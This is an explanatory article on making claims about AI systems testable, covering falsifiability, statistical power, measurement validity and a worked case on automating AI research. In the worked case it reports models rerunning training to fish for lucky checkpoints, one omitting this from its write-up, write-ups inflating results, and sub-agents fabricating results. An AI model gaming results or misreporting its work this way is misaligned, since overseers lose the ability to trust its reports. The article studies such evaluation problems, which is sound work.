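# Turning broad claims about AI systems into testable hypotheses about objectives, evaluation and failure

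## What makes a claim about an AI system testable

A claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is testable when someone can name, in advance, an observation that would count against it. Developers, customers, critics and regulators say that a model reasons, only predicts text, is aligned with human values, or can do research. People decide what to buy, release or forbid based on such claims, but most are too broad to test as stated.

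Two people can agree on a model's test scores and still disagree about whether it "reasons like an expert". In an invented example, a model solves 88 of 100 graduate-level physics problems, and physicists with doctorates average 80 on the same set. Leading systems do match or exceed expert-level scores on standardised tests in a range of subjects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. One person thinks the model draws inferences that stay valid when a problem has a structure it has never seen. The other thinks it completes patterns resembling its training text. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) distinguishes these two readings of "reasoning" in roughly the same terms. Both people would expect a high score on familiar kinds of problem, so a thousand more of those would not settle the disagreement, but problems with an unfamiliar structure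 might.

Claims about AI systems are hard to test partly because of their vocabulary. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) contrasts the views of two pioneers of neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton holds that large language models are intelligent and understand language, while Yann LeCun has ranked AI systems below a household cat. Nguyen argues that they are using one word for different facets of intelligence, and that clearer concepts would make the dispute more precise but would not end it.

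Even when people agree on what a capability term means, they still have to choose how to calculate a score for it. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already has some theory of capability, usually an unstated one. One of the seven open-source language models they tested had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, so simple averaging gives it equal scores on both. Item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty, estimated a higher ability on the word-category task because its questions were harder.

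Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that people evaluate a system in order to predict how it will do outside the evaluation. On that view, the two readers of the physics score should each write down how they expect the system to do on another set of problems. If their forecasts differ, they have something to test. If they cannot find any set of problems on which their forecasts differ, it is unclear what they disagree about.

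### Five terms

The words below recur throughout the subject, and people use several of them loosely. The examples all belong to the physics case.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement about an AI system that someone wants others to accept or act on | "This model reasons like an expert." |
| Hypothesis | A statement precise enough that a named observation would count against it | On 200 physics problems written after training ended, the model solves at least as many as a panel of physicists with the same time and tools. |
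| Training objective | The quantity that training adjusts the model to increase or reduce | The error in predicting the next word of a text |
| Evaluation protocol | Everything that fixes how a test runs | The 200 problems, the wording of the prompt, one attempt each, a calculator, a length limit, an answer key |
| Failure region | A describable and reasonably common set of inputs on which average performance falls below a set threshold | Problems posed in Swahili, if they make up at least 2% of use and the model solves fewer than 70% of them |

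The Swahili figures are also invented, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists weaker performance in languages that are less common in the training data as one of the limits of current systems. A single wrong answer may be the first sign of a failure region, but it is not one by itself.

### The model and the system around it

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed it an immense amount of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which may be a word or part of one. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text. Developers then train it further, and may use chosen examples of the work they want or reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises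 others. The rewards may depend on which answers people prefer or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is right.

A finished model has usually been trained on several objectives in sequence, so "it was trained to predict text" describes only part of its training. Its learned objective is the goal, if any, that best explains its behaviour after training. Knowing the training objectives is not enough to identify the learned one.

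Most people never use a model by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Such a system usually includes standing instructions from the company and filters that block harmful requests or answers. It often also includes "scaffolding", software that lets the model plan and act over many steps. A language model produces probabilities for the next word and the software draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. The system's sampling settings control how often the software draws less likely words.

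The EU Artificial Intelligence Act also distinguishes models from systems. Under the Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that frameworks like the Act seek to place distinct obligations on the providers of each. The distinction also matters for testing. If a chat product refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. Someone who downloads only the model gets no filter, so a test of the product is poor evidence of how the model will behave on their computer.

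### Refutable claims

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientific theories have potential falsifiers, meaning possible observations that would show them to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how he contrasted general relativity with psychoanalysis. Einstein's theory predicted a definite shift in the apparent position of stars near the sun, different from the Newtonian figure, and Arthur Eddington measured the shift in 1919. Popper thought psychoanalysis made no such risky predictions, because an analyst could explain a man drowning a child by repression and a man diving in to save one by sublimation.

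Like psychoanalysis, the claim that a model "only predicts text" can often be made to fit any result, since a correct solution and a blunder both count as predicted text. To make the claim refutable, its defender has to specify something a mere text predictor could not do, for instance by predicting that the model's accuracy on a type of puzzle will collapse once the puzzles stop resembling anything in the training data.

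Whether a test can refute a claim also depends on the claim's logical form. "This assistant never reveals customer data" is a claim about every case, so one leak refutes it. "This model can find security flaws in banking software" claims only that something is possible. One success establishes it, but repeated failures don't refute it, because a better prompt or more computing time might have worked. A tester who wants to refute such a claim first has to fix the tools, the budget and the number of attempts.

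### No hypothesis is tested alone

Suppose now that the hypothesis is refutable on paper and the prediction fails. The model was to solve at least 80 of 100 new physics problems, and it solved 55. The natural conclusion is that the hypothesis is false, but that does not quite follow. The tester derived the figure of 80 from the hypothesis $H$ together with a number of auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$: that the answer key is correct, that the length limit did not cut the model off in mid-calculation, that the new problems are about as hard as the old ones. In symbols,

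$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \rightarrow O,$$

where $O$ is the predicted observation. If $O$ fails to appear, logic tells the tester only that at least one item in the bracket is false.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a failed prediction in physics shows there is an error somewhere in the group of propositions behind it, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). Quine (1951), in *Two dogmas of empiricism*, extended the idea to all knowledge. He argued that statements about the world meet experience "only as a corporate body", and that a person can hold on to any one of them by making drastic enough changes elsewhere.

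Good scores also need assumptions to support a conclusion. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write this as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where $M(F)$ is the measured scores of a set of models, $A$ is the assumptions, and $I$ is the inference. Even inferring a model's expected performance on further questions of the same kind requires support. They give three conditions that are jointly sufficient: the test data are independent of the model (so nobody trained it on them), the items are independent draws from one fixed population, and there are enough items. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. Inferring "reasoning" from the score requires further assumptions.

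Popper's answer to this problem is the most useful one for testers. He allowed a theory to be rescued from a failed prediction by changing another assumption, provided that the change brings new predictions which could themselves fail. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from its Newtonian path. They kept Newton's theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein eventually explained the oddity. Both proposals met Popper's condition, since each gave astronomers somewhere to look.

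The same rule applies to AI systems. Someone who blames the length limit for the score of 55 must expect a higher score with a longer limit, and the tester can rerun the problems to check. The reply that the model "wasn't really trying" can't be tested if the person making it can name no circumstances in which the model would try. Testers with steady access to the same model are also better placed than the astronomers were, because they can change one assumption at a time and run the test again. This narrows down which assumptions could be wrong, although it doesn't remove Duhem's problem, since every rerun brings assumptions of its own.

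### False alarms and power

A single black swan refutes Popper's example, "all swans are white", but most hypotheses about AI systems concern rates. One wrong answer does not refute "at least 90% correct", so testers need statistics. Suppose the null hypothesis, the statement that a statistical test tries to reject, is that a model solves at least 90% of mechanics problems of a certain kind. Before the test, the tester decides to draw 20 problems at random and to reject the null hypothesis if the model gets five or more wrong.

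If the model's true rate is exactly 90%, it will still make five or more errors by chance in about 4.3% of such tests. This is the test's false alarm rate, or Type I error rate. Power is the chance that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false, and it depends on how far the model's true rate is below 90%. The power of this test is about 76% for a model whose true rate is 70%, but only 37% for one at 80%, so a model well short of the standard passes nearly two times in three. With 100 problems and a cut-off of 16 errors, the false alarm rate stays near 4% and the power against the 80% model rises to about 87%.

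So a pass on a small test is weak evidence. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, likewise note that finding a failure region proves a system is not robust, but passing a targeted set of tests does not certify that it is. They also warn that practitioners often use just 10 to 50 cases and choose what to test next, and when to stop, as the results come in. The percentages above hold only because the tester fixed the sample and the cut-off in advance. With the standard methods, someone who checks for significance after every case and is willing to go on indefinitely is certain to eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

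### The argument for an evaluation science

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers and testers do too little to make their claims testable. Sciences, it argues, have theories about what they study and can express them as testable hypotheses. Their instruments must give consistent readings, their results must hold outside the laboratory, and scientists revise the instruments over time. The paper contrasts this with the habit of producing static benchmarks, or fixed question sets, that everyone expects to be obsolete within months. It also objects to vague targets, especially "general intelligence".

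Weidinger and colleagues use the thermometer to illustrate how measurements get revised. Early thermometers disagreed with one another, so their makers looked for a more reliable liquid, and calibrating the instruments taught physicists more about temperature. Measures of car safety also changed. The industry first blamed drivers, but the focus later moved to measuring the "crashworthiness" of the vehicle, which in Europe has since grown to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. For AI, Weidinger and colleagues propose a loop between tests before release and monitoring afterwards. For example, if monitoring shows that users misread and misapply generated code that runs correctly, testers should start measuring legibility too.

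This argument rests on an analogy with thermometers, which may not hold fully. Thermometer makers turned out to be measuring one quantity, but if Nguyen is right that intelligence is a bundle of separate facets, better instruments may never converge on a single reading. Nguyen also stresses that AI has advanced mostly through large-scale experiments and benchmark scores, with rather little explanatory theory, which is awkward for the argument. Jo and Wilson discuss a similar view, that benchmarks are engineering tools that need only be quick and roughly informative. They accept this use but hold that it still commits the evaluator to assumptions, which cause harm once others reuse the scores elsewhere. That seems right. A crude score can be enough for a developer choosing between two versions of a model, but a hospital that wants to rely on the claim that a model "reasons like an expert"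 needs to know what would have shown the claim to be wrong.

### Objective, protocol and failure

The claim about the physics model could fail in three ways. First, training could have rewarded agreement with an answer key, so that the model learned to give the answer a textbook would print, even where the textbook is wrong. Because textbooks are seldom wrong, the model would still score high on a careful test, with no large group of problems lowering its average, but the claim that it reasons its way to its answers would be false. Second, the model could have learned just what its makers hoped, but the testers could have given it eight attempts at each problem and counted the best, while users get one. The score of 88 would then not describe what users will see. Third, the training and the test could both be sound and the score accurate, but the model could solve only four in ten of the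 problems it receives in Swahili. Ruling out one of these possibilities leaves the others open, so the objective, the protocol and the failures each need their own hypotheses.

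## Breaking a broad claim into hypotheses

A broad claim often combines smaller claims with different logical forms. Suppose a company advertises that its coding assistant can fix a certain kind of bug, usually does fix it, never deletes a user's files, is better than a junior programmer, and asks before taking risky steps because the company trained it to. A tester needs different evidence for each of these five claims.

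### Five logical forms

One success is enough to establish a *can* claim, but other people should be able to reproduce it. That guards against a lucky guess or hidden help from a programmer, but it doesn't show how often the assistant succeeds. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AI Scientist-v2, whose developers submitted three machine-written papers for blind review at a 2025 conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, so the system can write a paper that passes that kind of review, but three papers are too few to show how often it does. Kirgis and colleagues add that generating papers is cheap, so a developer could submit many and report only the acceptances.

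A claim that something *usually* happens is a claim about a rate, so testing it requires a sample from a stated population. If the tester draws bugs at random from last year's reports about one bank's payment software, the result supports a claim about that software. It is weaker evidence about video games, which may have different kinds of bugs.

No number of clean sessions can prove that the assistant *never* deletes files, though a single deletion would refute the claim. If the assistant deletes files in a fraction $p$ of sessions, the chance of seeing no deletions in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$. So after 1,000 clean sessions, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the assistant deletes files in fewer than about one session in 330. At 100,000 sessions a day, that still allows deletions in about 300 sessions daily. Defending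 "never" requires a different kind of argument, for instance that the software around the model has no permission to delete anything.

Testing *better than* requires a fair comparison. The programmer and the assistant should get the same bugs, access to the code and amount of time, or the claim should state the differences. For example, the comparison is unfair if the programmer gets an hour with an unfamiliar program that was in the assistant's training data.

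*Because the company trained it to* is a causal claim. The assistant may ask before risky steps because its developers trained it on examples of asking, but it could also have picked up the habit from cautious programmers in its pre-training text, or be following the product's standing instructions. Watching it ask more times won't show which explanation is right. The developers could train two versions from the same base model, leave the examples of asking out of one, and compare them under identical instructions. They would need several training runs of each version, since runs can differ by chance. Outsiders can seldom do this, so they usually have to rely on weaker evidence.

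### From a loose concept to a measurement

A claim's logical form does not settle what its words mean. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, point out that social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring concepts with disputed definitions, such as democracy and ideology. They adapt a four-level framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001.

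Wallach and colleagues give the example of testing how often an AI system produces demeaning text. The evaluators start with the *background concept*, everything people might mean by "demeaning", and narrow it to a *systematized concept*, an explicit account of what they will count. Wallach and colleagues warn that a dictionary-style definition, such as text with dehumanising or offensive associations, is still too loose, so they break it down further into linguistic patterns, such as equating a social group with an animal or a disease. In this example, the *measurement instrument* is a classifier trained to spot those patterns. Applying it to the system's outputs yields the *measurements*, a yes or no for each output.

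Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, which relied on crowdworkers who had only a high-level definition to work from. Each worker had to use their own idea of what a stereotype is, and those ideas may have contradicted one another, so it is hard to say what the scores measure.

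Writing the definition down also separates the question of whether the patterns capture what people mean by "demeaning" from the question of whether the classifier finds those patterns reliably. Only the second question takes technical training to argue about. Without a written definition, a critic who thinks the evaluators have misunderstood the concept has to look for the misunderstanding in the code or the annotators' instructions.

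### Fixing the quantity before the method

In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues extend the framework, arguing that evaluators need to be as explicit about contexts and metrics as about concepts. The workshop version includes a template for measurement tasks: the *amount* of a *concept* in a *population* of *instances*. For example, a tester might measure the share (amount) of demeaning text (concept) among all the replies a chatbot gives British users in a month (population), with each reply as one instance.

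Filling in the template requires choices that are easy to miss, such as whether to count replies or users. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is demeaning, and each user gets 100 replies a month. Only 0.1% of replies are demeaning, but nearly 10% of users will see at least one that month if the bad replies are randomly distributed. Both figures are correct, so a company could quote the first and its critics the second.

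In clinical trials, researchers define the quantity they want to estimate, called the estimand, before they choose how to estimate it. This includes deciding how to treat cases such as patients who stop taking the drug. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts this approach to AI. Its estimand has four parts: a metric, a population, a way of acquiring the data, and a way of summarising the metric over the population. The third part covers how to handle missing data and disagreement between annotators. Someone testing an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps, would also have to decide whether a run that crashes counts as a failure.

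Binette and Reiter show that a respected method for estimating error can be a poor way to choose between models. They repeatedly drew samples of 2,000 California census districts and trained two simple models on each sample to predict house prices: a linear regression, with a typical error of about $200,000, and a decision tree, with a typical error of about $74,000. They compared the models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a model on all the examples but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every example. Across 50,000 repetitions, the error estimates were almost exactly right on average, but the method picked the worse model about 75% of the time. In most samples the regression looked better than the tree, so its estimated error must have been enormous in a minority of samples to bring the average up to the correct figure. Someone choosing between the two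 models has only one sample, so accuracy on average is little use to them.

An estimand needs four more entries to become a hypothesis about an AI system: a threshold, the model version, the date, and the result that would count against the claim. For the coding assistant, "our assistant fixes bugs" might become a hypothesis that the bank can check: "Version 3.1, as sold on 1 December 2026, with one attempt and one hour per bug, fixes at least 70% of the bugs that customers reported in this bank's payment software during 2026. A fix counts if the bank's tests pass and a reviewer accepts the change. A 95% confidence interval entirely below 70% would count against the hypothesis."

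### AI help with definitions

Explicitly defining a contested concept takes a lot of work, which is one reason evaluators skip it. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research and Cornell University, tested whether a language model could produce a usable first draft. The drafts were meant to follow a fixed format of sentence patterns with slots to fill. One pattern for hateful rhetoric is text that refers to a [target group] and conveys a [hateful expression] towards it, with a list of possible values for each slot.

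Agarwal and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to write definitions in two ways. In the direct method, the model wrote the definition from instructions, quality criteria and the format. In the multi-agent method, one copy of the model reviewed the literature, others played a panel of experts, and others drafted and criticised the definition. They tried both methods on hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, and translated a published human account of each concept into the same format. One expert per concept then spent about 15 hours scoring all three versions from 1 to 5.

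For hate-based rhetoric, all three versions got the lowest score for clarity. For digital empathy, the direct method scored 4 for clarity and the multi-agent method 1, although the multi-agent method left a record of how it had reached its definition. The human versions often scored lower than the AI drafts, but the original papers were not written for this format, so Agarwal and colleagues do not take this as evidence that AI is better at the task. The most common fault in the AI drafts was inconsistency. One defined a target group by a list of protected characteristics and then left some of them out of the permitted values. Another reduced emotional support to a search for phrases like "here for you".

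They also measured how far two definitions of the same concept agree. They labelled a set of texts under both definitions and calculated how well the labels from one predicted the labels from the other. For each label $g$ in the target definition, the score is

$$R_g = 1 - \frac{CE_g}{H_g},$$

where $H_g$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the other definition's labels and $CE_g$ is roughly the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no help at all. The averages ran from about 0.35 to 0.51 for hate-based rhetoric and from only 0.12 to 0.32 for digital empathy. Two teams could both report that they had measured a chatbot's "empathy" and have measured rather different things.

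This result is early, based on two concepts and two experts, both of them co-authors. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the drafts lead to better measurements. They defend the drafts as a starting point for people to correct, arguing that the usual alternative is no explicit definition at all.

### A worked example: "AI can automate AI research"

People who forecast very fast AI progress often rely on the claim that AI can automate AI research, since AI systems that improve AI could speed up their own development. The claim is too vague to test. "Can" leaves open how often AI succeeds, "automate" leaves open how much people help, and "AI research" covers everything from watching a training run to inventing a new training method. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided the research work at a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from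 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it.

Three studies from the second half of 2026 provide evidence on narrower versions of the claim. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers give to AI agents. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method as good as one invented by humans. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open research questions. The table lists a hypothesis based on each study.

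| Narrower claim | Population and instances | Amount | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents finish assigned tasks unaided | Tasks of two to four human hours that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents in October 2026 | Share finished without human intervention | Under 50% |
| A model can invent a method as good as a human one | One training problem with a published solution that the model has not seen | Share of the human method's gain | Under 100% at equal training time |
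| Agents can answer open research questions | Questions from two unpublished conference papers | Score out of 6 from the papers' own authors | A score in the "reject" range |

OpenAI published rates but set no pass mark, so the 50% threshold is arbitrary. The other two hypotheses are about what can happen, so a failed test counts against them only for the models, budgets and time limits tested.

Of the assigned tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents finished 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, the rate also varied by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

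The hypothesis in the table narrowly fails, though it would have passed with a threshold of 40%. The population of tasks matters more than the threshold, because researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if researchers now give agents harder tasks, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks suit agents.

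*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) illustrates how much the population of tasks matters. Naam compares the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time on benchmarks and inside companies, measuring length by how long a person would need. His benchmark figure is 33 times the one from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the one from Google's. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. Some of it may come from his method, since he estimated the benchmark figures from a general capability index, but that alone probably doesn't explain a factor of 33.

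Owen and Bye describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage after pre-training, that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) and no internet access. The point of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

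On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method. Even that part seems to have been copied from earlier techniques. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up didn't mention its own. Epoch AI would have reached a different answer if it had taken the write-ups at face value.

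Newer models soon made the same test harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper, and it searched the starting code for "SDPO". Owen and Bye believe that memory explains most of its score. Testing this causal claim directly would require training the same model without the paper, which only OpenAI could do. Even with that advantage, Astra did not match SDPO, and neither did Fable 5 in a separate run where it was given the paper's text. So these models seem to have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

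Kirgis and colleagues took the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so no agent could look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data a model receives has changed. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

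They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken GPU environments. The authors found the literature reviews impressive and the first hypotheses sensible, but the agents dropped those hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both spent less than half of their model budget. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and continued.

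Before the runs, twelve of the collaborators forecast the results, and their median probability that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. So the group was too pessimistic about engineering, but its doubts about the research were sound.

This result has several limitations. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions their own way. The test covered only two questions, although a rerun of one with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues say that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so they could not test the company's strongest model. The same limit may have held Fable 5 back in Epoch AI's test. Both companies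 have since released newer models.

OpenAI's figures and the two rejections are compatible, because the studies used different tasks and different standards of success. Someone who saw only the figures might conclude that AI research is about half automated, or from the rejections alone that automation has hardly begun. The findings also fit the expectations of researchers interviewed two years earlier for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), who rated engineering as easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

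### When the parts add up to the whole

A person worried about runaway AI progress might object that they meant AI systems could take over the whole process by which AI improves, not that they could do tasks of two to four hours. They might add that three partial answers don't show whether such a takeover is close.

Success rates on individual steps can sometimes predict success on a whole project, but only under assumptions about how the steps combine. Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent completes each with probability 0.46, independently of the others. It finishes the project about 2% of the time, because $0.46^5 \approx 0.02$. If the agent can recognise a failed step and gets up to three independent attempts at each, its chance of completing a step rises to $1 - 0.54^3 \approx 0.84$, and its chance of finishing the project to about 42%. The success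 rate on a single attempt is 46% in both cases, but that figure does not measure the agent's ability to notice its own failures, which accounts for the difference.

The other two studies give mixed evidence on that ability. Epoch AI's researchers had to check the models' write-ups because the write-ups inflated the results. In Kirgis and colleagues' runs, subordinate agents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. When the agents reviewed their own papers, they correctly never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so these reviews don't show whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or just reject everything.

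The claim that AI will greatly speed up research can be true even if agents can't do all of it. If agents instantly did the work that now fills 80% of researchers' time, and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go at most five times as fast, since $1/(1-0.8) = 5$. Kirgis and colleagues accept that faster progress may not require agents to answer open-ended questions, and they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on such questions. Their two rejections are therefore better evidence against "AI can do a whole research project alone" than against "AI will greatly speed up AI research".

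Even so, the objection has some force. In Kirgis and colleagues' runs, the agents did well on the literature, the first hypotheses and the engineering, but the papers still failed. A checklist of those parts would not have tested the agents' judgement about when to stop, start again or spend more of the budget. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar gap. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, not even the two that top its capability index. A tester who breaks a claim into parts should therefore treat the rule for combining them as another hypothesis, and also test some whole projects.

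### Who chooses the definition

Someone has to define "AI research", and the definition can determine the answer. Wallach and colleagues give the example of hate speech, which can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing in society. A chatbot could do well by one definition and badly by the other, and no experiment can show which is right. Wallach and colleagues argue that people with a stake in the result, such as users, policymakers and members of marginalised groups, should help choose the definition, which they can do only if it is written in words they can follow.

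The choice of definition can also be biased. An AI company may prefer one that makes its agents look useful. Sceptics can be biased too, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The co-authors could not agree on whether the agents had lacked creativity or judgement, or had simply become stuck on their first conclusions. They published the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public, so that others could judge.

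It is sensible to choose a definition that suits the decision at hand, and to fix it before anyone sees results. A manager deciding which tasks to hand to agents needs a figure like OpenAI's. A government worried about how fast AI could improve itself needs a definition based on the speed of progress, and should ask people outside the AI companies to help write it. Simulated experts like those in the Microsoft study cannot replace these people, as Agarwal and colleagues themselves say.

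## Whether a test measures what the claim names

A tester can define "reasoning" carefully and still fail to measure it, by choosing questions that a model could answer from memory. Psychologists face the same problem with intelligence tests, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods of checking for it.

### Criteria, constructs and five kinds of validity

Accuracy on a particular set of physics problems is a criterion, a property that a tester can measure directly. Reasoning is a construct, an abstract property that a tester can measure only through indicators, such as scores on several kinds of problems. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the tester measured. The same score can therefore support a claim about accuracy on the physics problems without supporting a claim about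 reasoning. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

They sort the evidence into five kinds. The examples of failure in the table are invented.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover everything relevant? | A physics test has no questions on heat. |
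| Criterion | Do scores agree with an accepted standard, or predict a later result? | Models with high scores do no better on real graduate exams. |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended construct, and only that? | A reasoning test mostly rewards memory for facts. |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | A model's accuracy collapses once the answer options are gone. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use and interpret the scores? | A school replaces its tutors with a model that is good only at multiple choice. |

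Construct validity includes convergent validity, which means that the score correlates with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity, which means that the score does not simply track something else. It also includes structural validity, which means that the parts of the test relate to one another as the theory of the construct predicts.

A claim about exactly what the tester measured mainly needs content and external validity. A claim about a different criterion also needs criterion validity. For example, someone who uses a science benchmark to predict results on PhD qualifying exams should show that benchmark scores predict exam results. Having shown this, they can use the benchmark for that purpose without settling whether it measures reasoning, knowledge or something else. Construct validity is required only when a claim is about the construct itself, such as reasoning,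 or depends on it.

### Three claims from one score

Salaudeen and colleagues apply this scheme to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. AI developers have used high GPQA scores to support both narrow and broad claims.

The narrowest claim is that AI systems can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers by Salaudeen and colleagues, concludes that GPQA mostly supports this claim. Experts wrote the questions and do better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions test specialised knowledge. The benchmark may still leave out some topics, which a systematic comparison with the subfields of each science would identify. The guide also says that GPQA results generalise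 to other graduate-level assessments, but *Measurement to Meaning* describes this as unverified without a comparison to other multiple-choice science tests. The second view is safer, because a benchmark that resembles an academic exam may not predict results on one.

A broader claim is that AI systems can generally answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences. GPQA has no questions from medicine or engineering, and its format may miss the deeper analysis that open-ended questions would require. The experts' scores provide a useful comparison, but the evidence lacks a study that correlates models' GPQA scores with their results on real graduate exams, or that tracks the same models' performance on later scientific work. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that this claim needs more evidence than the benchmark provides.

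The broadest claim is that AI systems have general reasoning abilities that transfer beyond human specialisms. GPQA largely fails to support this claim. To support it, GPQA would have to cover many types of reasoning, and its scores would have to agree with those on other reasoning tests and carry over to tasks outside science, such as logic puzzles. How much GPQA measures reasoning rather than knowledge is also unclear. Its makers tried to separate the two by letting people search the web for answers, but Salaudeen and colleagues note that the time limit may have made the questions harder for people in a way unrelated to reasoning.

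A model that scores well on GPQA may still reason well in general, since the missing evidence could come from other sources. Salaudeen and colleagues call their grades subjective, and for simplicity they considered only the evidence in the original GPQA paper.

### How benchmark makers defend their tests

GPQA has gaps even though it is a respected benchmark, so other benchmarks may have them too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) selected 445 papers that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The search began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those for relevance, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445.

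One reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, and a second reviewer independently did the same for 46 of the papers. Their average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The percentages below are therefore approximate, and small differences between them mean little.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar, the obvious first check of convergent validity.

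Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a benchmark the size of GPQA, a score of 80% has a margin of error of nearly four points either way, so a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead between models is real.

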